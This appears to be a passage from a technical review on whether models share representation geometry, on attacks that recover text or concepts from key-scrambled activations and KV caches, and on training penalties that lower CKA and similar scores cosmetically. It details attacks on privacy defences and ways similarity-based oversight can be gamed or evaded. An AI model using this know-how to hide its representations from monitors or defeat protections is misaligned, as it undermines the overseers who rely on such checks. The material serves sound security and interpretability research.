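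*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that some similarity scores rise with model size even when the representations share nothing. CKA, which compares the two Gram matrices, is above zero for unrelated representations. Its average over random pairings is about the effective number of dimensions divided by the number of items, so two unrelated models with 100 effective dimensions each would score about 0.1 on 1,024 items. Larger models tend to have more dimensions. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the highest score over all pairs of layers, so a large model has more chances to score high by luck. Neighbour overlap has a much lower baseline of about 0.01, which doesn't depend on dimensions.

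To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the items so that images no longer went with their own captions, and recomputed the highest score each time. They set a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded, then rescaled the real score *s* to (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), or to zero if *s* was below τ. For example, a score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.20.

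Over 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The models also placed the same items near each other, but at different distances. Gröger and colleagues conclude that representations converge in their local neighbourhoods, and find little evidence that their overall geometry does.

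*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changes two things at once, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore adds a global measure that ignores exact distances. It is the share of links that two models' minimum spanning trees have in common, where a minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the items. In the earlier example with three compounds, the distances are 3.16 from A to B, 5.10 from A to C and 2.83 from B to C, so the tree consists of the links A–B and B–C.

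This overlap also grew with model size after the same correction. When You and colleagues required the two models to agree on distances as well, the scores dropped at both scales. At one setting, a link whose length differed by 10% between the models counted as 0.39 of a full match, and the scores kept 35–39% of their original value. So the distances along shared links may typically differ by about 10%. In their view, models agree on which items are related, near and far, but much less on the exact distances.

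Shi and colleagues replied that the tree contains little new information. It includes every item's link to its nearest neighbour, and both links in the three-compound example are of this kind. In the pairs they studied, such links made up about 88% of the links the two trees shared. The other shared links were more common than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues did not establish that they increase with model size.

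Shi and colleagues also argue that Gröger and colleagues' correction can remove a real trend. The threshold depends on the layers with the most effective dimensions, which may not be the layers that match best. Suppose a small model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.10, and a large model scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.30. The corrected scores are 0.33 and 0.29, so the small model now ranks higher. In one family of language models, the correction turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared the middle or last layers instead of taking the highest score, the trend kept its direction. They conclude that whether the overall geometry converges remains an open question.

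### Consequences for blind alignment

All these studies used paired examples to measure similarity, and most of the debate is about whether similarity grows with capability. Mapping concepts between two particular models depends on how similar those models are and whether a search can find the match without paired examples. A flat trend in CKA therefore doesn't mean that a given pair of models is safe. For text encoders, mini-vec2vec is more direct evidence than any similarity score. It starts by comparing relations between distant clusters and ends with nearly one rotation for the whole space, so it could hardly work if these encoders shared only local neighbourhoods.

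The dispute matters more for a materials model and a language model, which differ about as much as an image model and a text model. If the two share their overall geometry, an outsider can try mini-vec2vec almost unchanged. If they share only neighbourhoods, both might place barium carbonate next to strontium carbonate but put carbonates at different distances from sulphides. Cosines between cluster centres could then mislead the outsider, and a single rotation might fit one region and fail in another. The outsider could compare lists of neighbours instead, but that requires the same compounds in both spaces. Without them, the outsider would need a flexible translator like vec2vec, which needs more data and often fails to train.

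If You et al. are right, the developer is somewhat worse off, because links between neighbourhoods would help a mapper join local matches into one map. How much they would help depends on the few shared links that aren't between nearest neighbours. If Shi et al. are right that it is still unclear whether models share an overall geometry, the developer can't rely on its absence as a defence.

Shi and colleagues discuss another critique, *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), in which neighbour overlap between vision and language models collapsed on much larger collections of items. With a million items, the ten nearest neighbours are so close together that they rarely match across models. The overlap remained when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, to 10,000 out of a million. An outsider who can match only these broader neighbourhoods might recognise a vector as a carbonate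 without knowing which one, but that may be enough for concept mapping.

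## Attack tests of systems that scramble representations with a secret key

The text encoders in the blind-matching experiments were protected only by their differences from one another. Data-privacy researchers have built systems that scramble representations with a secret key, and have tested them against attacks. Most of these systems let a client use someone else's hardware without revealing a prompt or a document, so the attacker wants to recover text rather than concepts. The results still matter for concept mapping, because a mapper who can identify the scrambled vectors for "barium" and a few hundred other words can use them as paired examples to find directions.

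### Counting the possible keys

Designers of permutation keys often argue that an attacker could never guess the key, as Luo and colleagues did for CENTAUR. The 768 coordinates of BERT-Base can be ordered in 768! ways (the product of all whole numbers up to 768), or about 2⁶²⁵⁹. Even 32 items can be ordered in about 2¹¹⁷ ways. PermLLM, in which a client and a server share the computation and shuffle some intermediate values, relies on the same kind of count.

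Even when there are too many keys to try one by one, an attacker can look for something that stays the same under every key. If the key permutes coordinates, each vector keeps the same numbers in a different order. The vector (3, 1, −2) might become (−2, 3, 1) or (1, −2, 3), but sorting gives (−2, 1, 3) each time. *When Shuffling Fails* (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which Thomas and colleagues reconstructed prompts from permuted activations by comparing the sorted vectors with sorted vectors that the public model produces for candidate words. A sorted list of 768 numbers is nearly unique, so the 768! possible keys give little protection if the attacker has the original model.

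### A shuffle that changes nothing

Yi and colleagues targeted KV-Cloak, a system that protects a transformer's KV cache. The cache holds intermediate vectors for every token the model has read, so the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. Companies that serve language models often store these vectors on other machines, where an operator could read them.

KV-Cloak processes the cache in blocks, typically of 16 tokens, with one row of numbers for each token. It applies a secret rotation to the rows, adds a secret marker to one of them, shuffles them, and mixes them together with another secret rotation. The marker lets the owner undo the shuffle later. Only the shuffle is new for each block. There are 16!, or about 21 trillion, ways to shuffle 16 rows, and the designers treated this number as the main barrier to an attack.

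The attacker in this study had the public model, could send prompts through the protected system, and could read the protected cache for those prompts and for other users' prompts. The attacker did not have the secrets or the other users' text.

The weakness appears when a prompt repeats a single token. All 16 rows are then identical, so shuffling them changes only the position of the marker. Each position results from 15! different shuffles, which leaves

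16! / 15! = 16

distinguishable results. In general, *b*! shuffles of *b* rows collapse to *b* results. Two different markers would raise the number for 16 rows to only 16 × 15 = 240. The differences between the 16 results depend on the secrets that KV-Cloak reuses, so an attacker who has observed all of them can work those secrets out and then undo the scrambling on other users' blocks.

Yi and colleagues tested this on 3,000 real user prompts and 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and recovered every token in every complete block. A test prompt of 2,048 tokens revealed enough about the secrets in all 100 trials, but one of 512 tokens never did. The method doesn't recover the order of the tokens within a block. A language model asked to guess the order put 29% of tokens in the right place and got one of 602 prompts entirely right. Even without the order, an attacker given the wording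 around a private detail, such as a password or card number, and a list of 100 candidates picked the right candidate 97.5% of the time.

The attack works on the first layer, where each stored vector depends only on its own token. An attacker with the public model can therefore compute the vector for every token in the vocabulary and look up each unscrambled row in that list. Vectors in later layers also depend on the surrounding text, and Yi and colleagues make no claim about them.

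Changing the reused secrets reduced recovery to 0.4% while the attacker kept using the old estimates, but recovery returned to 100% once the attacker repeated the test prompt under the new secrets. The researchers found the same collapse in PermLLM and in Thomas and colleagues' version of a shuffle-only defence. They did not go on to recover tokens from either, which would require a separate method for each design.

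As a replacement, Yi and colleagues propose encrypting the stored cache in the ordinary way and decrypting it only in a trusted environment. In their tests, protecting a prompt this way took up to 555 milliseconds, compared with about 33 for KV-Cloak. This method works for stored vectors, but not for vectors that an untrusted machine has to compute with.

### The best result for a rotation key

ConjFormer, the design from *Privacy from Symmetry* that runs a transformer on rotated vectors, did far better. The client fine-tunes a public model on private data, rotates the weights and uploads them to a server. The client keeps the embedding table and the final layer, which converts vectors back into words. The server has access to the original public weights, the rotated fine-tuned weights and every rotated vector that passes through the model. It follows the protocol but tries to identify the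 client's tokens.

Without the rotation, the server can compare each vector with the public embedding table and list the closest tokens. After fine-tuning on medical abstracts, the correct token was among the ten closest 36–39% of the time for three sizes of GPT-2 and 17% of the time for Llama 3.2 1B, a newer model. With the rotation, that comparison fails, and the best remaining attack put the correct token in its top ten at most 1.3% of the time. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, was between 1% lower and 0.4% higher than for ordinary models with the same fine-tuning.

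Calling the remaining recovery near-random, as the paper does, is somewhat generous. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so random guessing would include the right one 0.02% of the time with ten guesses and 0.2% with 100. On the medium-sized GPT-2, the best attack found the correct token among 100 guesses 5.5% of the time. Each run tested only 128 tokens, so figures around 1% amount to one or two correct answers per run.

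The good result depends on three conditions. First, the client must fine-tune the model privately and change it substantially. If the embedding table is unchanged from the public version, an attacker can identify almost every token from the lengths of the vectors. After fine-tuning, the same attack recovered none. The paper deliberately used a high learning rate to move the model away from the public version.

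The public weights are another reason to fine-tune. Belikov and Fedotov (2026), in *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)*, explain that they break two older systems, STIP and KV-Shield, which permute a model's weights with a fixed key. An attacker who has the original weights can line up the two versions and read off the permutation. ConjFormer makes this harder by giving each block of the transformer an extra rotation *O* as well as the shared rotation *U*. However, the extra rotation cancels in a product of the two weight matrices that determine the attention scores. Call those matrices *W*₁ and *W*₂. The server sees *OW*₁*U*ᵀ and *OW*₂*U*ᵀ, and

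(*OW*₁*U*ᵀ)ᵀ(*OW*₂*U*ᵀ) = *UW*₁ᵀ*O*ᵀ*OW*₂*U*ᵀ = *UW*₁ᵀ*W*₂*U*ᵀ

Every block therefore gives information about the same *U*. This attack was the strongest in the paper, and it became less effective the more the client fine-tuned.

The second condition is that the embedding table stays secret, and the third is that the server has no known pairs. The paper acknowledges that known text or a reused key could allow stronger attacks. Changing the key alone wouldn't remove all the clues, because the attention scores are the same under every rotation. A server could record the scores each token produces by itself and use them to recognise the token after the client changes the key. More fine-tuning changes the scores and makes the old records much less useful.

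*Privacy from Symmetry* tests attacks based on lengths, weights and attention scores, but not blind alignment of the activations, which a rotation key does nothing to prevent. Blind alignment could plausibly work here, because in the unrotated models 14–34% of tokens were still closest to their own public embedding after fine-tuning, so the new table kept much of the old arrangement. Both tables also cover the same vocabulary, which makes matching easier than it was for text encoders that had no passages in common. A server could also fine-tune its own copy on similar public abstracts and use that as the reference. Whether blind alignment would succeed is an open question, so the 1.3% figure applies only to the attacks in the paper.

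### How many known pairs are enough

Recovering a rotation exactly takes as many independent pairs of original and rotated vectors as there are dimensions, but an attacker can make a useful estimate with fewer. In *SHARD*, Kurilenko (2026) measured this on a search system that stores one vector per document, reduces the vectors to 192 dimensions, and applies one secret rotation to all of them. The attacker had pairs for a few documents and used Procrustes alignment to estimate the rotation.

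In one test, the attacker tried to pick out each remaining document's original vector from among 10,000. In another, the attacker had a reference collection of 100,500 paragraphs that included the 500 protected ones.

| Known pairs | Correct vector ranked first | Correct paragraph ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 0% |
| 50 | 72.2% | 53.5% |
| 100 | 100% | 99.8% |
| 192 | 100% | 100% |

With 100 pairs, the recovered vectors still had an average cosine of only 0.62 to the originals, but they just needed to be closer to the right document than to any other.

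Kurilenko explains why recovering only part of a vector can be enough to identify its document. If the known vectors cover *s* independent directions out of *d*, the attacker can work out what the key does to those directions but not to the rest. For a new vector that points in a random direction, the attacker recovers a share *s*/*d* of its squared length on average. With 32 pairs in 288 dimensions, that share is one ninth, or a cosine of about 0.33. In a test of this size, Kurilenko measured 0.36, and the correct document ranked first among 10,000 in 98.8% of cases. Two random directions in 288 dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.1 of zero, so 0.36 is easy to distinguish from a chance match.

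The 99.8% figure requires a reference collection that contains the protected paragraphs. When Kurilenko removed them, the closest remaining paragraph shared only about 3% of its words with the target. A concept mapper doesn't need such a collection, because once a compound's rotated representation is roughly back in the original space, an existing toxicity probe can read it, provided the known pairs cover the direction that the probe uses.

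### Separate keys for separate regions

Kurilenko designed SHARD to limit the damage from known pairs. It does not scramble the few coordinates that vary most, so the system can still use them for a rough search. SHARD also uses these coordinates to sort the documents into groups, then rotates the rest of each vector with its group's secret key. In the materials model, oxides might have one key and sulphides another, so a leaked list of oxides would reveal nothing about the sulphides' key.

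This slows an attacker whose known pairs are scattered at random. With a single key, 32 pairs were enough to identify at least 90% of documents. With 16, 64 and 256 groups, the attacker needed 512, 2,048 and 8,192 pairs. But the number needed within each group stayed between 32 and 36, so an attacker who can obtain pairs from one chosen group still needs only a few dozen.

Kurilenko also tested an attack on short news items, using a network that turns vectors back into text. The attacker had everything except the group keys. Word overlap with the original text, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.24, compared with 0.67 when the attacker also had the keys. Using only the unscrambled coordinates, the attacker reached 0.33 in one version of the system and 0.54 in another, so ignoring the scrambled part removes some of the protection. With eight known pairs from the group, the attacker reached 0.34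 and 0.56.

Changing the keys regularly gives limited protection. Kurilenko created two copies of a collection of 10,000 documents with independent keys, shuffled both, and tried to match them. Comparing the scrambled vectors directly did no better than chance, but comparing their lengths matched 99.6% of documents, and comparing the unscrambled coordinates matched 99.9%. Giving each document its own key barely helped, because lengths still matched 99.4%. Lengths and unscrambled coordinates both worked almost perfectly even when the two copies shared only a quarter of their documents. An outsider who once identified a compound could therefore recognise it after the developer changed the key.

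SHARD also has an easier task than a neural network. It stores vectors and computes their inner products with a query, and the client can rotate the query to match each group. A network that ran on these vectors would need a separate version of its weights for every group.

### Fresh mixing for every batch

Unlike the systems described so far, Belikov and Fedotov's GELO does not reuse a secret, which changes which information survives the scrambling. It divides the work between an ordinary graphics processor, whose memory the attacker can read, and a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the hardware that even the operator can't inspect.

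Let *H* be a table with one row for each token in a batch. The trusted side chooses a random invertible matrix *A*, sends *AH* to the graphics processor, and receives *AHW*, where *W* is a public weight matrix. It then multiplies by the inverse of *A* to get the correct answer, *HW*. It uses a new *A* for every batch.

A rotation key mixes the coordinates within each vector, but GELO mixes the vectors of different tokens. If *A* is orthogonal, the table of inner products between coordinates survives:

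(*AH*)ᵀ(*AH*) = *H*ᵀ*A*ᵀ*AH* = *H*ᵀ*H*

For example, suppose two tokens have the vectors (3, 1) and (0, 1), and *A* has rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The attacker sees (1.8, 1.4) and (−2.4, −0.2). The squares of the first coordinates add up to 9 before and after multiplying by *A*, so the attacker learns the total but not that one token accounts for all of it.

GELO protects a prompt but would not prevent concept mapping. The coordinates and the weights keep their original meaning, so the attacker can still tell which direction represents toxicity. With a toxicity probe *w*, the attacker can use *H*ᵀ*H* to compute the sum of the squared toxicity readings over the whole batch. GELO hides only how the readings are distributed among the tokens.

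To hide the total as well, Belikov and Fedotov add a few rows of random noise before mixing. The trusted side generates this noise and can discard it afterwards, so accuracy barely drops. In the strongest setting, the noise rows make up 5% of the batch and are ten times as long as the real ones. Their squared length is therefore a hundred times as large, and together they contribute about five times as much to the table as the real tokens.

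Belikov and Fedotov attacked their own system with ICA and similar methods. When the noise rows were no longer than the real ones, the best 5% of vectors recovered from larger batches were almost exact, with a cosine of at least 0.97. In the strongest setting, 95% of the recovered vectors had a cosine below 0.28. They also trained a network to detect which texts had contributed to a batch. Against weak noise, it gave the correct texts 82% of its probability, versus 6% by chance. Stronger noise reduced this sharply.

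Knowing some of a batch's tokens gave the attacker little help with the others until more than 90% were known. A known token reveals its own contribution to the mixture, but not how *A* mixes the remaining tokens, and the next batch has a different *A*. With a rotation key, in contrast, each known pair reveals something about the key, which is the same for every other vector.

GELO's matrix operations added about 20–30% to the processing time at most batch sizes. A simple prototype was 5.5 times slower than an unprotected model, mainly because of the time spent transferring data between processors. The trusted side also has to run the first few layers and the last one itself, and it checks for the kind of repeated tokens that defeated KV-Cloak.

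### Noise that nobody can remove

Noise does more harm when it stays in the vectors. Kurilenko tested this kind of noise with differential privacy, a formal guarantee that limits how much the released data can depend on any one document. Replacing a document can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of *e* to the power ε, apart from a very small allowance for failure. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, which is strong protection. At ε = 500 the factor is so large that the guarantee is meaningless.

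The test covered eight combinations of text encoder and document collection. Without noise, search quality ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7 on a scale of 0 to 1. At ε = 1 it was at most 0.011, so the search engine was useless. At ε = 512 it was still at most 0.062, but an attacker with the clean vectors could match at least 96% of the noisy vectors to their originals. Search quality came close to SHARD's in only three of the eight combinations, all at ε = 32,768, where the attacker matched at least 99.5% of the vectors.

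At ε = 512, the noise ruined the search but hardly protected the documents, probably because linking a noisy vector to its original takes less precision than searching. An attacker only needs the noisy vector to be closer to its original than a few thousand unrelated vectors are, while a search engine has to rank documents whose similarities to the query differ only slightly. Kurilenko tested the simplest kind of noise, added separately to each vector, and a more selective method might do better.

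Adding separate noise to each vector is an even weaker defence against concept mapping, because an outsider can reduce the noise by averaging. Suppose the noise in each compound's toxicity reading is ten times the gap between toxic and harmless compounds. A single reading is then useless, but averaging over 10,000 compounds divides the noise by 100, reducing it to a tenth of the gap. An outsider who knows which compounds are toxic could then find the toxicity direction, while the overseer still could not tell whether one new compound is toxic.

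In *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to get more protection from less noise. In their system, AloePri, the client takes a public model and secretly shuffles its vocabulary, as in the scheme from *DeepInvert*. The client then adds noise to the weights and transforms them with invertible matrices to hide the shuffle. Because the client adapts the weights to the scrambled input, the errors partly cancel.

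AloePri shows that scrambling is practical for very large models. Lin and colleagues report that a 671-billion-parameter model scrambled this way lost 0 to 3.5% in accuracy and ran about as fast as before, while several published attacks recovered fewer than 5% of the tokens. They found that some earlier methods, which disturb only the data, reduced accuracy by more than 30% and still let attackers recover over half the tokens.

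Its security is less certain. A fixed vocabulary shuffle leaves word frequencies unchanged, so the new number for "barium" appears as often as the old one did. Lin and colleagues list frequency counts among the threats they consider. Known text would be a bigger threat, since anyone who has both the original and shuffled versions of a sentence learns the new number of every token in it. The result of under 5% also comes from tests with existing attacks. KV-Cloak was one of the leading defences of its type until Yi and colleagues designed an attack specifically for it.

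### Implications for a fixed key on a restricted model

The tests differ in whether the system reuses its secrets, whether the attacker has known pairs, and what public reference is available. The results in the table are not directly comparable because the attackers tried to recover different things.

| System | Reuses secrets | Known pairs | Public reference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KV-Cloak | Yes, except the shuffle | Attacker's own prompts | Original model | All tokens, without their order |
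| One rotation for all documents | Yes | 100 | Collection that includes the documents | 99.8% of paragraphs |
| SHARD with 256 groups | Yes, within each group | 8,192 | Original vectors | 96% of documents |
| ConjFormer | Yes | None | Original model before private fine-tuning | Correct token in top ten at most 1.3% of the time |
| AloePri | Yes | None assumed | Original model | Under 5% of tokens |
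| GELO with strong noise | No | None | Not used in this attack | 95% of recovered vectors have a cosine below 0.28 |

Two of the systems that reuse secrets withstood attack, but their attackers had no known pairs. This is a problem for a restricted model, which has to use the same key for every input because its weights must match the key. GELO avoids reuse by having trusted hardware undo the mixing after every protected multiplication, but it does not hide what each direction means.

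In another respect, the materials model could be harder to attack than KV-Cloak or ConjFormer, because the attacks on both relied on the original public model, either as a dictionary of vectors or as a source of weights to compare. If the laboratory trains the materials model from scratch and never publishes an unscrambled version, an outsider has no such original to use, and the heavy fine-tuning that ConjFormer needs is unnecessary. The outsider would have to use a different model that has learned similar chemistry. That model would be a much rougher reference, and using it would require something like vec2vec. If the laboratory instead fine-tunes a public chemistry model, the materials model will have the same weaknesses as ConjFormer.

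Known pairs are harder to rule out. An outsider who can run compounds of their choice through the model and read the scrambled activations knows which compound each vector represents. Running the same compounds through a public model would give approximate pairs, and SHARD's results suggest that even a few dozen exact pairs can be useful. The outsider may not need the key, because if they know which compounds are toxic, they can train a new probe directly on the scrambled vectors, and a rotation makes this no harder. A fixed rotation key can therefore protect activations only from people who don't know which inputs produced them.

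The developer could change the key from time to time, which would make any stolen estimate of the old key useless. For a rotation, this takes little compute, since the developer only has to convert the weights once for each new key. But the lengths, distances and attention scores would stay the same, so an outsider could use them to match new activations to old ones and carry over the concepts already mapped. To prevent that, the developer would also have to train the model further, as ConjFormer's client does. The overseer would then have to recheck every probe, because the key accounts only for the rotation and not for the changes made by training.

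## Training experiments that penalise a similarity score

A secret key changes how an outsider sees the materials model's representations, but it leaves the distances between compounds alone. Training can change the distances too. The developer could add a similarity penalty to the training objective, so that the model learns to minimise

task loss + λ · *S*(materials model, language model)

The task loss measures how wrong the recipes are. *S* measures how closely the model's representations resemble those of a chosen language model, the reference. λ sets how much the resemblance counts. At each step, the developer runs a batch of compounds through both models, computes *S* from the two sets of vectors and adjusts only the materials model.

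*S* could be the cosine similarity between the two models' vectors, their CKA score, or the success of an aligner trained to map one space onto the other. Researchers have tried penalising all three, but mostly to diversify a group of networks so that they don't all make the same mistakes.

### Cosines between raw coordinates

The simplest penalty is the average cosine between the two models' vectors for the same compound. A quarter turn moves barium carbonate from (3, 1) to (−1, 3), and the cosine between these vectors is zero because 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. The same holds for every vector in two dimensions. With more dimensions, the model can group its coordinates into pairs and give each pair a quarter turn. This reduces the penalty to zero but leaves the model's CKA score with the reference at 1, so the penalty achieves no more than a rotation key would.

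*Enhancing Diversity in Bayesian Deep Learning via Hyperspherical Energy Minimization of CKA* (Smerkous, Bai and Li, 2024) makes the same point about permuting a network's channels. Yunis's thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), may describe a real case. Yunis trained a series of image classifiers and prevented each new one from using the weight directions that had mattered most in the earlier ones. By CKA, the resulting networks were about as similar as ordinary networks trained from different random starting weights. Yunis concludes that they had very likely learned permuted versions of the same features.

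In practice, a cosine penalty can still change the arrangement. In *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?*, Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026) penalised similarity between experts, the subnetworks whose outputs a mixture-of-experts model combines. On a dataset of app screens, a cosine penalty reduced the average CKA between experts from 0.48 to 0.21. But CKA rose again when the penalty was very strong, so a low cosine does not guarantee a low CKA.

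### Lowering CKA without hiding anything

Adding irrelevant variance to a model's representations lowers its CKA score, but rotating them does not. Suppose the reference represents compounds with 100 features, one per column of a table *X*. The columns are centred, orthogonal to each other and of length 1. The materials model copies all 100 columns and adds one more, which is orthogonal to the rest, has length 10 and contains numbers unrelated to chemistry.

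The Gram matrix of *X* has size √100 = 10, where size means the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The extra column adds a matrix of size 10² = 100, so the new Gram matrix has size √(100 + 10⁴). The inner product of the two Gram matrices is 100, because the extra column shares nothing with *X*. Therefore

CKA = 100 / (10 × √(100 + 10⁴)) = 1/√(1 + 10⁴/100) ≈ 0.10

By this score the two models are almost unrelated, yet the materials model still contains every feature of the reference. A toxicity probe made for the reference would work on the materials model immediately, as long as the probe ignored the extra column. A mapper would soon notice that a single direction accounts for half the total variance. Deleting that direction brings the CKA score back to 1.

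Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved a general result of this kind. Take two identical copies of a representation, divide the items in one copy into two groups, and move one group further and further away in a fixed direction. The CKA score between the copies approaches

ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖*m*‖²/*L* × √*D*

Here ρ is the share of items in one of the groups, *m* is that group's average vector, *L* is the average squared length of all the vectors, and *D* is the effective number of dimensions. If the network moves one item out of 10,000, the first factor is about 0.0001. If that item's vector had an average length and *D* is 100, the score approaches 0.001, although the other 9,999 items have not moved.

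The shift doesn't have to affect the network's output, because the next layer can be insensitive to the direction of the shift. Davari and colleagues also show that two classes can move apart this way while the same boundary still separates them with the same margin. In experiments, they used optimisation to make CKA scores high or low with little change in the networks' behaviour.

### What happened under a CKA penalty

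In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021), Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues tested whether training would find such solutions without being given one. They used stitching, in which the first part of one network feeds into the last part of another through a small connecting layer. They first stitched a trained image classifier to itself. The connecting layer was linear and initially passed everything through unchanged, so the CKA score across it was 1. They then trained only this layer, using the usual classification loss plus a penalty on CKA.

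The score fell below 0.7, while accuracy barely changed. Networks of this type trained from different random starting weights scored 0.92 on average after stitching, and a smaller type scored 0.88. By CKA, the network was therefore less similar to itself than to a separately trained network. The penalty had changed only a single linear map, and whitening would undo such a map if it is invertible. Csiszárik and colleagues warn that work like theirs could help someone evade similarity-based detection.

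Yunis applied a CKA penalty while training whole networks. In the image experiments, Yunis trained a group of classifiers one after another and penalised each new one for resembling a randomly chosen earlier one in its middle layers. Linear probes trained on the group's combined representations classified images from a different dataset correctly 35.7% of the time, compared with 29.8% for a group trained without the penalty. This suggests the penalty made the networks learn different features from one another.

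In the language experiments, Yunis trained small transformers on simple stories and tested them on Simple English Wikipedia. The CKA penalty did not improve the average loss, which was 7.69 with it and 7.68 without it. Four modified versions of the penalty scored between 7.69 and 7.72. Yunis also compared the networks' gradients, which show how changing each activation would change the prediction error. In the image classifiers, the penalty had reduced the similarity of both representations and gradients. In the language models, CKA was low between representations but as high as before between gradients. Yunis concludes that the language models had learned to satisfy the penalty without changing their predictions.

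How they did so is unclear. Yunis suggests that language modelling leaves less room for real variety because it uses more of the network's capacity. Each batch also contained only 64 sequences, each represented by nearly 200,000 numbers, so a network might have lowered the score just by moving information between words. The modified penalties addressed this and other suspected loopholes, but none did better than ordinary training.

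Kim and colleagues measured how much a CKA penalty between experts reduced accuracy. On the app screens, average CKA fell from 0.48 to 0.05, while accuracy fell from 52.7% to 52.1%. For predicting deaths from hospital data, CKA fell from 0.43 to 0.30 and accuracy from 86.5% to 86.3%. The losses are small partly because the team considered only values of λ that kept performance on validation data within two percentage points of the original. All the experts also received their input from the same frozen encoders, so the penalty could not remove the information they shared.

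A CKA penalty may work especially badly if the developer starts from a copy of the reference. CKA is the cosine of an angle, and Smerkous and colleagues point out that a cosine hardly changes when the angle is close to zero. At a CKA score of 0.99, the angle is about 8 degrees, and the penalty's gradient with respect to the angle is only 14% of its value at a right angle. They replaced CKA with a penalty that grows rapidly as the angle shrinks, and report that groups of image classifiers trained with it kept their accuracy.

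### The variance that CKA ignores

CKA can also be high when two representations share little of the important information. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, adjusted random numbers to make them more similar to recordings from the brains of monkeys performing tasks. In one dataset, the CKA score came close to 1 while the artificial data still revealed less about the task than the real recordings. The researchers attributed this to CKA's emphasis on the directions with the most variance. The optimised data matched those directions early, and matched directions with less variance only when the score was already very high.

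A CKA penalty acts mainly on the directions with the largest variance, because each direction counts in proportion to its variance squared. Suppose the two models share a direction for crystal structure with a variance of 100 and one for toxicity with a variance of 1. If the materials model replaces the crystal-structure direction with an unrelated one and leaves the toxicity direction unchanged, its CKA score drops from 1 to about 0.0001.

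Another score might not do better. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) found that CKA often missed the removal of directions that probes relied on, while a distance based on Procrustes alignment did consistently well. In the example with 100 features, a normalised version of that distance gives 0.71 instead of 0.10, but it also drops to 0.10 if the extra column has length 100 instead of 10. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes a benchmark of more than 20 similarity measures in which none was consistently best.

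Developers also have no obvious target score, and a rule such as "below 0.3 is safe" would have no general basis. Cloos and colleagues measured how high each score had to be before the artificial data revealed nearly as much about the task as the recordings did. For one Procrustes-based score, this threshold was about 0.5 in one dataset and 0.8 in another.

### Goodhart's law and its forms here

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target. CKA may describe the similarity of two ordinary networks fairly well because neither was trained to change the score. Under a penalty, training favours whatever changes lower the score with the least harm to task performance, and a cosmetic change often does less harm than a new way to represent chemistry.

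| How the score can fall | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Large variance that later layers ignore | Davari and colleagues' theorem and experiments | Demonstrated as a way to manipulate CKA, but not identified in penalised training |
| Shared content stays in directions with little variance | CKA's emphasis on large directions | Inferred |
| Shared content moves to other layers | Yunis suspected this in language models | Inferred |
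| Nonlinear recoding | Calculation | Inferred |
| The model moves away from one reference but not from others | Calculation | Inferred |

Experiments have also demonstrated the general problem. Csiszárik and colleagues lowered CKA without affecting accuracy, and Yunis lowered it without affecting gradients. No study has examined the internals of a penalised network to find out which change lowered the score.

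A simple nonlinear recoding can sharply lower CKA. Suppose the reference gives each compound two independent numbers, *x* and *y*, that both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. If the materials model uses *x* and *y* + 10*x*² instead, CKA drops to about 0.007, because *x*² accounts for nearly all the variance of the second number and has no linear correlation with *x* or *y*. A linear aligner could no longer recover *y* well, but a small neural network could, by learning to subtract 10*x*².

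A model penalised for similarity to only one reference model can still resemble others. If two language models have a CKA score of 0.9 with each other, a materials model that scores zero with one could still score up to √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.44 with the other. If the two language models score only 0.7, the limit rises to 0.71. An outsider can choose any language model for the comparison, including one released after the developer has finished training.

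### Penalising a trained aligner

A more direct approach is to train an aligner and penalise the materials model when the aligner succeeds. Wald, Ulrich and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring new ways*, did this with image classifiers. They trained a new network alongside a linear aligner. The aligner learned to predict the new network's activations from those of a finished network, while the new network learned to classify images and make the aligner fail.

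The method worked well at the layer the researchers chose. In the middle of the network, the two representations became almost completely dissimilar by CKA, a similarity score that the training did not target. The new network classified 94.3–94.6% of test images correctly, depending on the layer, compared with 94.7% without the penalty. A version of the penalty based on correlation was much less stable. At the first layer, accuracy fell to 85% with the weakest setting and to an average of 37% with the strongest.

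The difference was mostly local. Other layers in the same block also became dissimilar, but similarity rose sharply in the next block. When Wald and colleagues penalised several layers at once, similarity dropped less at each one. A mapper who can read every layer could therefore try those the penalty had barely affected. The networks also continued to make many of the same mistakes. On a scale where 0 means errors coincide only as often as chance predicts and 1 means they always coincide, the penalty reduced agreement from 0.52 to about 0.45.

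There is some evidence that the penalised networks differed from more than the particular reference they were trained against. Wald and colleagues repeated the procedure with different starting networks and found that two penalised networks from different runs were even less similar to each other than to the networks they had been trained against. But all of these networks had the same architecture and learned from the same images, so we can infer little from this about how a materials model would compare with an unfamiliar language model.

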